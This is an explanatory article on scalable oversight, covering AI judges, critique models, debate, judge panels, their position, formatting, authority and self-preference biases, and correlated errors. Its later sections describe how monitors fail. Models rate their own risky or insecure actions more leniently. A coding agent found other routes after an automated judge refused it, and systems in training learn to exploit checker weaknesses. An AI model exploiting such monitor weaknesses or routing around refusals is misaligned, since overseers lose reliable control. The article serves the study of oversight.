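# Errors and biases in scalable oversight, and whether AI can be relied on to check AI and government decisions

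## What it means for AI to check decisions, and how a check can fail

Scalable oversight is the family of methods that let a weaker or busier overseer supervise systems whose work it could not check unaided. The overseer often has help from AI, and is sometimes an AI itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the problem, uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Its owner could judge the work properly by inspecting the room for a few hours, but doesn't have time to do that for every training example, so the owner relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as visible dirt. A robot trained on that sign alone would score just as well by pushing the mess under a rug. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses on a different difficulty, which is supervising systems that may outperform people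 at most of the skills a task requires.

People use AI to check decisions for both reasons. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County is an example of the first, volume. Each year the court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases, which ask it to rule for the creditor because the defendant never responded. According to *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request verifying more than a dozen legal requirements. The files in the study's sample averaged about 55 pages, and the law students who annotated them took 14 minutes per case.

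Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic now runs an automated reviewer, built on its model Claude, over every proposed change. By October 2025, OpenAI's equivalent was handling more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*).

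The other reason is that some work lies beyond the reviewer's expertise. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), the material may be very technical (machine code), very complex (a corporate network), or slow to show its effects (a new gene in an ecosystem). In practice, reviewers can lack both time and knowledge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python spent around fifty minutes reviewing each code example. They still caught far fewer of the planted bugs than AI models did, mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, but also because they did not always know the software libraries involved. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI work to overwhelm human oversight long before the work exceeds experts' understanding.

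### The main forms of oversight

A checker is any person, model or combination of the two that reviews a decision or an output. The simplest automated checker is an AI judge, a language model that rates an output, chooses between outputs or rules on a claim. OpenAI uses one in its coding tool, Codex. When an action would take the coding agent outside the restricted area in which it may work freely, a second model approves or refuses the action. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, in which 720 went to this judge and it refused seven.

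A critique model points out faults, and a reviewer gives the verdict. McAleese and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT, which takes a question and an answer and comments on quoted passages of the answer. Contractors working with it could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own.

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a version in which both systems state an answer and then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them won. The hope is that the judge can recognise a flaw they would never have found alone once the opponent points it out. This depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question for each setting.

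In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, with no opponent, and the judge questions it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned the system the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise. They also tested open consultancy, in which the system picks the answer itself. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline for evaluating debate, but *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in the judge's position.

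A reward model learns from a user's feedback what the user wants, then scores another system's behaviour during training. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains a simple assistant this way, uses that assistant to help evaluate a more capable one during its training, and repeats the process. To train a system that writes novels, for example, the user would rely on simpler assistants to summarise plots and check grammar instead of reading every draft in full.

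In weak-to-strong training, the overseer gets no help. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong models on labels from weaker ones to test whether the strong models would learn the task without also learning their weak supervisors' mistakes.

Most of these methods can either judge finished work or produce the scores from which a model learns. Errors are harder to contain when the scores are used for training, because training reinforces whatever scored well. AI judges and automated code reviewers are in daily use, but Bodkin and colleagues say there is no documented case of a leading AI lab using the research protocols, such as debate, in production.

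### False acceptances, false alarms and the base rate

A checker can make two kinds of error on a decision. It can pass a wrong decision, which is a false acceptance, or flag a right one, which is a false alarm. Identifying either error requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict established independently of the checker. McAleese and colleagues observed both kinds. CriticGPT found hundreds of mistakes in training data that human raters had marked "flawless", so the raters had made false acceptances. CriticGPT also raised false alarms by reporting bugs that did not exist.

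The share of a checker's flags that are correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of decisions that are wrong before any checking. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and that a checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. It flags 40 wrong decisions and 95 right ones, so only about 30% of its 135 flags are correct. If the base rate were 1%, the same checker would flag 8 wrong decisions and 99 right ones, and only about 7% of its flags would be correct.

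| Of 1,000 decisions | Base rate 5% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 10 |
| Caught | 40 | 8 |
| False acceptances | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 29.6% | 7.5% |

More than nine flags in ten are now mistaken. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well the checker works. At the 5% base rate, it gives the right verdict on 895 of 1,000 decisions, but accepting every decision without checking would give the right verdict on 950.

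The base rate depends on what counts as wrong. Worledge and colleagues examined 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have blocked the judgment, while 32% had errors that called for an amended filing first. If the hypothetical checker above looked for the first kind of defect, 25% of its flags would be correct, compared with 79% if it looked for the second.

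The catch rate is also hard to measure when dangerous actions are very rare. OpenAI's traffic contained too few to test the Codex judge on, so Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases. The judge refused 90.3% of the synthetic cases in which the agent overstepped its task, and 0.9% of real requests. The true share of dangerous requests is unknown, but if it were one in 1,000 and both rates held, about nine in ten refusals would be false alarms. That may be tolerable in this setting, because a refusal does little harm when the coding agent can find another route, as it did after four of the seven refusals in the snapshot.

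Tuning a checker to miss fewer errors usually makes it raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques covered more real problems but also invented more. For the code reviewer that engineers see, Trębacz and colleagues accepted fewer catches in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. Under their rule, a finding is worth reporting if the chance that it is correct, times the value of catching the error, exceeds the effort of verifying it plus the expected damage from a false alarm. Applying the rule to the table without that damage, catching an error must be worth more than about 3.4 times the effort of investigating a flag at the 5% base rate, and more than 13 times at 1%. During training, the same team prefers an over-sensitive checker, because a missed error matters more there than a false alarm.

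### Why repeating a check cures only one kind of error

An obvious response to an unreliable checker is to run it again. Whether this helps depends on why it errs.

Repeating the check works well if the errors are random. Suppose the checker has a 20% chance of missing a wrong decision on each pass, independent of the other passes. Taking the majority verdict of three passes cuts the miss rate to 10.4%, and taking the majority of five cuts it to 5.8%. With five passes, the checker would miss about three of the 50 wrong decisions in the example instead of ten. False alarms would fall by a larger proportion, from 95 to about eight.

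Systematic bias is error that leans in one direction, and repeating the check does not remove it. Suppose the ten missed decisions are all debt claims filed after the legal deadline, and the checker never compares the filing date with the deadline. Five passes will then all miss the same ten claims. Averaging brings the result closer to the checker's typical verdict, which does not help when that verdict is wrong, and the agreement among the passes may make the mistake look better supported than it is.

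Burns and colleagues found that their weak supervisors' labels were biased in a specific way because the weak models lacked ability. The errors depended on the individual case, which made them much harder to deal with than errors spread evenly at random. Standard corrections for bias mostly assume that someone knows what the bias is, and here nobody did. Human reviewers have biases too. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) names two that matter for oversight: automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny, and confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

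A different checker may catch what a biased one misses, provided that it makes different mistakes. Errors are correlated when two checkers go wrong on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of the 50 wrong decisions. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same 4%, or two decisions, on average. If they miss exactly the same cases, ten still get through and the second checker has added nothing. This can happen even if neither checker leans in one direction, for example because both do badly on long documents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warned of a version of this problem in 2016, noting that combining several reward functions makes cheating harder but that some bad behaviour may still score well on all of them.

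When one model both does the work and checks it, it may miss its own errors. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues found that 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by the AI led to a revision, compared with 53% of its comments on human-written changes, and concluded that the reviewer remains similarly effective on both. This is only partly reassuring, because the comparison counts only the comments the reviewer made and so leaves out any bug that both the generator and the reviewer overlooked.

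In recursive reward modelling, each assistant learns from evaluations that an earlier assistant helped to shape, so small mistakes at the start could grow along the chain. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether this happens or whether training can dampen the mistakes.

### Two uses of AI checking, and what accountability means

AI checkers review both the outputs of AI systems, such as answers, code and the actions of agents, and the decisions of courts and government agencies. The arithmetic above applies to both. But an AI system in training can learn to produce whatever its checker accepts, and so learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Court filings are not trained against a checker, though the people who write them might adapt to it. Ground truth is also often easier to get for AI outputs, because a researcher can plant a known bug or use questions with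 known answers. To establish ground truth for the Los Angeles cases, Worledge and colleagues had to write annotation guidelines with judges and court attorneys, collect three independent readings of every case and take the majority.

Errors also harm different people. A false acceptance in debt court can lead to garnished wages for someone who never appeared to object, and defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases. Partly for this reason, the Default Assistant, which Worledge and colleagues built, makes recommendations and cites passages from the file but leaves the decision to staff attorneys and judges. Stanford University (2026) announced that its team is piloting and evaluating the tool. The Codex judge, by contrast, let 713 of its 720 requests proceed with no person involved.

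Accountability means that a decision-maker must explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI labs would meet this definition. The people responsible for a piece of research would explain it to independent auditors without AI assistance, and work on it would stop if they could not explain it. Accountability may also change how people check. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from 1996 in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. An AI checker can find evidence for the person judging the explanation, but that person still needs a way to know how often the checker is wrong and in which cases.

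## Biases of a single AI judge

An AI judge receives a prompt containing instructions on what to decide and the material to judge, such as a question with two answers or a code change. The prompt usually includes a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns a high or low score. The judge then scores each item or chooses between two, sometimes after writing out its reasons, and software extracts the verdict from the text.

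Bias can enter at each stage. A judge choosing between two items has to be shown one of them first, and the order can bias its choice. The items differ in length and formatting as well as in quality, and they may carry labels identifying their authors. When a model judges its own work, the conversation can reveal that it is the author even without a label.

The way software extracts the verdict also matters. A model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. One shortcut is to check only whether "A" or "B" is more likely to be the first token. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared this shortcut with the verdicts judges reached after writing a full response, using 924 pairs on which the judges did not naturally open with a verdict. Swapping the two options changed the shortcut's verdict on 89.7% of the pairs, but the written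 verdict on only 47.5%. Accuracy barely changed in most conditions, so the shortcut mainly misleads people auditing a judge for bias.

### Order of the options

To test for order effects, researchers show the judge the same pair of options twice, in opposite orders, and count how often its preferred option changes. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls each change a position flip. If one option really is better, exactly one of the two verdicts on a flipped pair is right, so swapping does not in itself lower accuracy. Flips do limit accuracy, however, and a judge that flips on 17% of pairs can be right at most 91.5% of the time across both orders.

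*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that median flip rate of 17% on JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions with objectively correct answers. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences between chatbot answers, the median was 9%. Both figures cover 16 judges, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that have it. Older studies had reported flip rates of 25% to 50%. The effect of harder questions varied by judge. Llama 3.3 70B went from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench.

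To test whether a judge favours one position, which a flip rate doesn't show, Norman and colleagues measured how far the first option's share of wins departed from one half. Across 21 judges, the difference ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, so one position won about 69% of Qwen's comparisons. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992, so running the same prompts again would have shown almost perfect consistency despite this bias.

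A judge can also change its verdict often when the order is reversed, yet favour neither position overall. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) gave AI judges 15 appeal cases that had divided the human judges, along with arguments for each side written by other models. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge. More than a third of the 20 judge configurations significantly favoured one position. GPT-5-nano on its lowest reasoning setting changed its verdict most often but had no significant lean, choosing the first party 51% of the time. Order had much less effect on strong models' answers to law-school admission questions, which have a fixed answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the choices changed only 0.5% to 6.2%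 of frontier models' answers, compared with 25% to 30% for small models.

A model can favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. When the same model compared pairs of summaries in both orders in *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever came second both times for 273 pairs, and whichever came first both times for only 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever came second both times for 794 pairs and whichever came first for one, although Norman and colleagues had measured a position bias of only 0.041 for it on MT-Bench. A bias measured with one task and prompt is therefore weak evidence about the bias with another.

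The order of the options can change an AI judge's choice even when the judge can find a good reason to prefer one of them. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a sound research design and a version with a planted flaw. Many chose the sound design in one order but the flawed one in the other. In the order where they chose correctly, the more capable models identified the flaw in their stated reasons more than 86% of the time.

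The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders, keep the verdict if it is the same both times, and otherwise record a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested this on 400 MT-Bench pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences rose by 4.7 percentage points. The method takes twice as many model calls and leaves every flipped pair undecided. The legal judge that flipped in 58% of trials would leave most cases for someone else to decide.

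### Length and formatting

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias by comparing the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, and found almost none (below 0.011 for all 21 judges). Soumik wrote pairs in which one answer has the same content as the other but is about 2.8 times as long. The right verdict is a tie, so any preference is bias. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

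Five judges appear in both studies:

| Judge | Lean to one position, 0 to 0.5 (Norman and colleagues) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Lean to padded answer, −1 to 1 (Soumik) | Lean to markdown, −1 to 1 (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
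| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.008 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Three of the five judges clearly favour padding in the controlled pairs, even though their correlations are close to zero. The most likely explanation is that ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which can hide the effect of length. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their single prompt. The judges could tell complete answers from truncated ones, choosing the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. AI judges may also assess wordiness more mechanically than people do. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found that AI judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings.

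Formatting affected four of the five judges more than length did. Soumik gave the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The human sample is small, but better readability can't easily explain a gap of up to 40 points.

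Soumik also tested a remedy that combined a five-criterion rubric, step-by-step reasoning and swapping the order of the answers. It raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but did not significantly raise it for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The highest agreement was 71%. Because agreement reflects every source of error, these gains do not show how much the preference for length or markdown shrank. Rewriting all the items in one format before judging would address the formatting problem more directly, and analysts can adjust scores for length afterwards.

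### Signs of authority

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a severe test of whether an authoritative tone can outweigh correctness. A model adds one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to a wrong answer without changing its claim, and rewrites the correct answer in a casual, hedged style. Because both answers change, a different verdict cannot be attributed to the citations alone.

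Labels allow a cleaner test because researchers can swap them without changing the text. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" on two pieces of creative writing moved GPT-4o's choices by 16 percentage points and a Gemini model's by 22. GPT-4o's choices moved by only 4 points for plain-language explanations. Judges most favoured text labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found the same ranking. The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the label, so reading them is a poor way to detect this bias.

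Citations may have a similar effect. Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested seven models on about 220,000 prompts, although not specifically as judges. Adding a citation, real or fabricated, raised the hallucination rate. The increase was 3 to 22 points when fabricated citations accompanied true claims. The prestige of the supposed journal made almost no difference. Whoever runs a judge can remove author labels beforehand, but a real citation is evidence, so someone has to check that each citation exists and supports the claim.

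### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output over another model's. Counting how often a model votes for itself is not enough to measure it, because a strong model's answers may really be better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define the bias as the rate at which a judge votes for its own answers minus the rate at which those answers are better. They split it into two parts:

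bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × unrecognised merit

Accuracy here means the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better. Unearned credit is how often the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. Unrecognised merit is how often it votes against its own answer when that answer is better.

Suppose a model compares its answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and its own answer is better on 60. It votes for itself on 54 of those 60 and on 20 of the other 40, so it awards itself 74 wins when it deserved 60. Unearned credit is 20/40 = 0.5 and unrecognised merit is 6/60 = 0.1, so the bias is 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. If the model had failed to recognise 20 of its better answers instead of six, the bias would have been zero, but the number of wrong verdicts would have risen from 26 to 40. Because the two kinds of error can offset each other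 in the net figure, Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on unearned credit.

Unearned credit does not prove self-preference either. A model probably finds the questions it answered badly hard, and a judge that cannot tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own by chance. To control for this, Roytburg and colleagues took each case where a judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, substituted another model's answer that had also lost, and measured the judge's probability of voting for the substitute. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the judge's probability of voting for its own answer exceeded its probability of voting for the substitute.

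The control was applied to the experimental designs of four earlier studies. On one set of maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 54% and other models' wrong answers about 34%, so a gap of 20 points remained. Llama 3.2 3B gave its own wrong answers 31% and other models' about 36%, so its apparent self-preference disappeared.

The paper's abstract connects its headline figure, 89.6%, to the results that remain statistically significant, but the introduction describes it as the share of measured self-preference that comes from the judge's uncertainty. The detailed results support the introduction. There, 89.6% is the average relative reduction in measured self-preference across 50 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, leaving out the four that involve news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge favoured other models' wrong answers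 over its own. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

The control therefore removes most of the measured effect, but a significant preference remains in 28 of the 54 combinations. Some of the largest remaining preferences are on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, where Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points. The judges were mostly models from 2024 or earlier. Asking them to reason step by step before voting, which an earlier study had recommended, reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others.

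This reanalysis changes the explanation for the errors more than their number. A judge that votes for a third of wrong answers still makes those errors, even if it does so regardless of who wrote the answers.

Newer models do not all favour their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other AI judges had rated within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it did the same for a designated answer when other models had written both. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. Scores ranged from −0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +0.31 for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

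The baseline in this method is an average over other models' answers, so a judge that likes a particular style and writes in it will still appear to favour itself. To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the more biased judges compare the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then chose the answer that won on most of these criteria. This reduced the measured bias by 31.5% on average.

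Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten models each select 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average score. After the researchers controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks, the remaining advantage was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale.

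### A model judging its own earlier actions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied a different effect, in which a model rates the same action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. They tested ten models on coding tasks and on actions with computer tools. In the baseline, the action appeared in a fresh conversation as part of the user's message. In the other two conditions, the model either rated the action in the same response that produced it or answered a follow-up question about it in its next turn. These two conditions resemble a coding agent reviewing its own change before submitting it.

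For code, the researchers could determine whether each proposed change was correct by running tests. They measured how well the ratings separated correct changes from incorrect ones using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct change gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

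The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 with a follow-up question and 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same response. The chance of the model ranking an incorrect change above a correct one therefore rose from about 1% to 11%. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for incorrect code than for correct code. An equal rise in every rating would have left it unchanged.

The effect also influenced safety decisions. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure code change when the change was presented as its own. Models rated some actions 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the actions were presented as their own. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting models reason more did not consistently help.

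Ordinary tests can miss this problem. A developer would probably test a monitor on a fixed set of examples with known answers, usually written by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues inserted another model's code into the conversation as though the monitor had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. It fell when the monitor rated code it had actually generated, perhaps because it recognises its own output. A test on fixed examples therefore overstates how well the monitor will work in use, and an approval threshold based on that test will let through more bad code than the developer expects.

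The remedy is to move the action into a fresh conversation before asking for a rating, and to test the monitor on its own output. A fresh conversation takes somewhat more computation because the system can't reuse what it computed in the original one. The experiments used short, simple tasks, so the size of the effect in long working sessions is unknown.

### Telling the judge who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues also told judges, in a fresh context, that a piece of code was their own or another model's. Each judge's average scores typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, a small difference compared with the effect of the conversation.

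Chae and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They paired a judge's own selection of story elements with another model's that the judge had scored about equally without labels. They then labelled each selection as the judge's own or another model's, sometimes falsely. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale compared with labelling it as another model's, while the true author made no significant difference. Compared with their unlabelled scores, six of the ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for work labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labelled as another model's.

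The two results are closer than they seem. A shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, and half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues were comparing the effect of labels with a much larger effect, whereas Chae and colleagues ran 4,800 evaluations, enough to detect a small one. The material also differs, since whether code has a security flaw is a matter of fact, while the originality of a story is largely a matter of taste.

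When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that another model had rewritten in a common style, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The effect may also be weaker in some newer models. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, telling that model or Claude Opus 4.6 that Claude had written a transcript shifted the model's rating by less than 0.2 points out of ten, though Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism.

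Shifts this small will rarely change the verdict on clearly good or bad work, but they can change it for work close to a pass mark. Leaving out the label avoids these shifts, but it would not have helped the self-monitoring models in Khullar and colleagues' main tests, where the conversation alone implied who had done the work.

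## Mistakes that several models share

A second model is a useful check only if it errs on different cases from the first. When both accept the same false claim, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. How often it happens depends on the two models' error rates and the correlation between their errors.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

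Take a large set of false claims, and let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of them that each checker wrongly accepts. Write each checker's verdicts as a column of numbers, with 1 for a false claim it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. The covariance of the two columns is the share of claims that both checkers accept minus *p*₁*p*₂, the share they would both accept if their errors were independent. It is also the correlation *r* times the two standard deviations, and a column of ones and zeros with mean *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Setting these two expressions equal gives

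false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%, or 5 false claims in 1,000. A correlation of 0.3 adds about 2 percentage points, so both accept about 25 in 1,000. The better checker accepts 50 of the 1,000 on its own. Its partner objects to 45 of those 50 (nine tenths) if their errors are independent, but to only about 25 (half) if the correlation is 0.3. At these error rates, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.69, at which point the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one accepts and so exposes none of its errors.

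A more independent second checker does not always reduce false agreement. Suppose the 5% checker is replaced with one that accepts 15% of false claims but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first checker's. False agreement rises slightly, to 2.6%, because the higher error rate outweighs the gain in independence.

### What a panel of judges is worth

Many evaluators use a panel of AI judges and take the majority verdict. If *k* judges are equally variable and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average vote is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of a single vote. For *n* independent judges it would be 1/*n* times. The panel is therefore worth

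effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A panel of *k* judges is worth *k* independent judges if their errors are uncorrelated. With any positive correlation *r*, the panel's worth levels off at 1/*r* independent judges as it grows, so if *r* is 0.4, a panel of any size is worth no more than 2.5. The same adjustment applies to other correlated evidence, such as several similar tests in a safety assessment.

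*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared errors among nine AI judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority label of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were already worth about 2.0.

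The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two other sentence-inference datasets and a set of chatbot comparisons, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But identifying the best judge requires knowing the correct answers, and a judge picked at random from the nine would have been right only 67.5% of the time on average. The panel fell much further short of what nine independent judges could have achieved. Kohli simulated judges that had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, allowing for some items being harder than others, and their majority was right about 94% of the time.

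All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity is therefore evidence that an answer is right, but much weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges of the same quality, who would have been wrong on about 0.02% of unanimous items rather than 9.1%.

Human annotators' mistakes were more independent of each other than the models' were. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset, while the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat favors people. They have one more vote than the models, and the majority of the same annotators defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them share is not counted as a mistake.

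Rewording the judges' prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number of votes almost unchanged, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.9. Standard methods of giving more weight to reliable judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. The exception was an unstable method that did better on one dataset but worse than a simple majority vote on another.

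A panel with few effective votes can still outperform its members. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 configurations of AI judges that validated labels for online shopping were worth only about 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed each of them. Differences in quality among the members seem to matter, because two weaker members can outvote a strong one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) formed all 455 possible three-model panels from 15 models. On average, the majority was 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

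Agreement between repeated runs of a single model is even weaker evidence that an answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. For 77% of the questions, at least 40 of the 50 answers were the same, and for 48% of those questions the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but no less accurate.

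### Failures that pairwise correlations hide

The formula for effective votes uses only the average correlation between pairs, which does not show how often a whole panel fails at once. Suppose three checkers each get two of the same four claims wrong:

| | Checker A | Checker B | Checker C | Claims all three get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| Panel 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 | none |

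In both panels, every checker has a 50% error rate and every pair shares exactly one error, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But in panel 1, no checker flags claim 1.

When every model gets a question wrong, no vote or system that picks one model's answer can get it right, so Chen calls the rate of such questions a ceiling. In a test of 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models missed the same 17, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.1%. The count is small, and some of the 17 may be automatic grading errors, since a wrong or overly strict answer key counts against every model at once. The observed rate exceeded the prediction by more as the pool grew, so pairwise correlations are most misleading for large panels.

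### Whether errors converge as models improve

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

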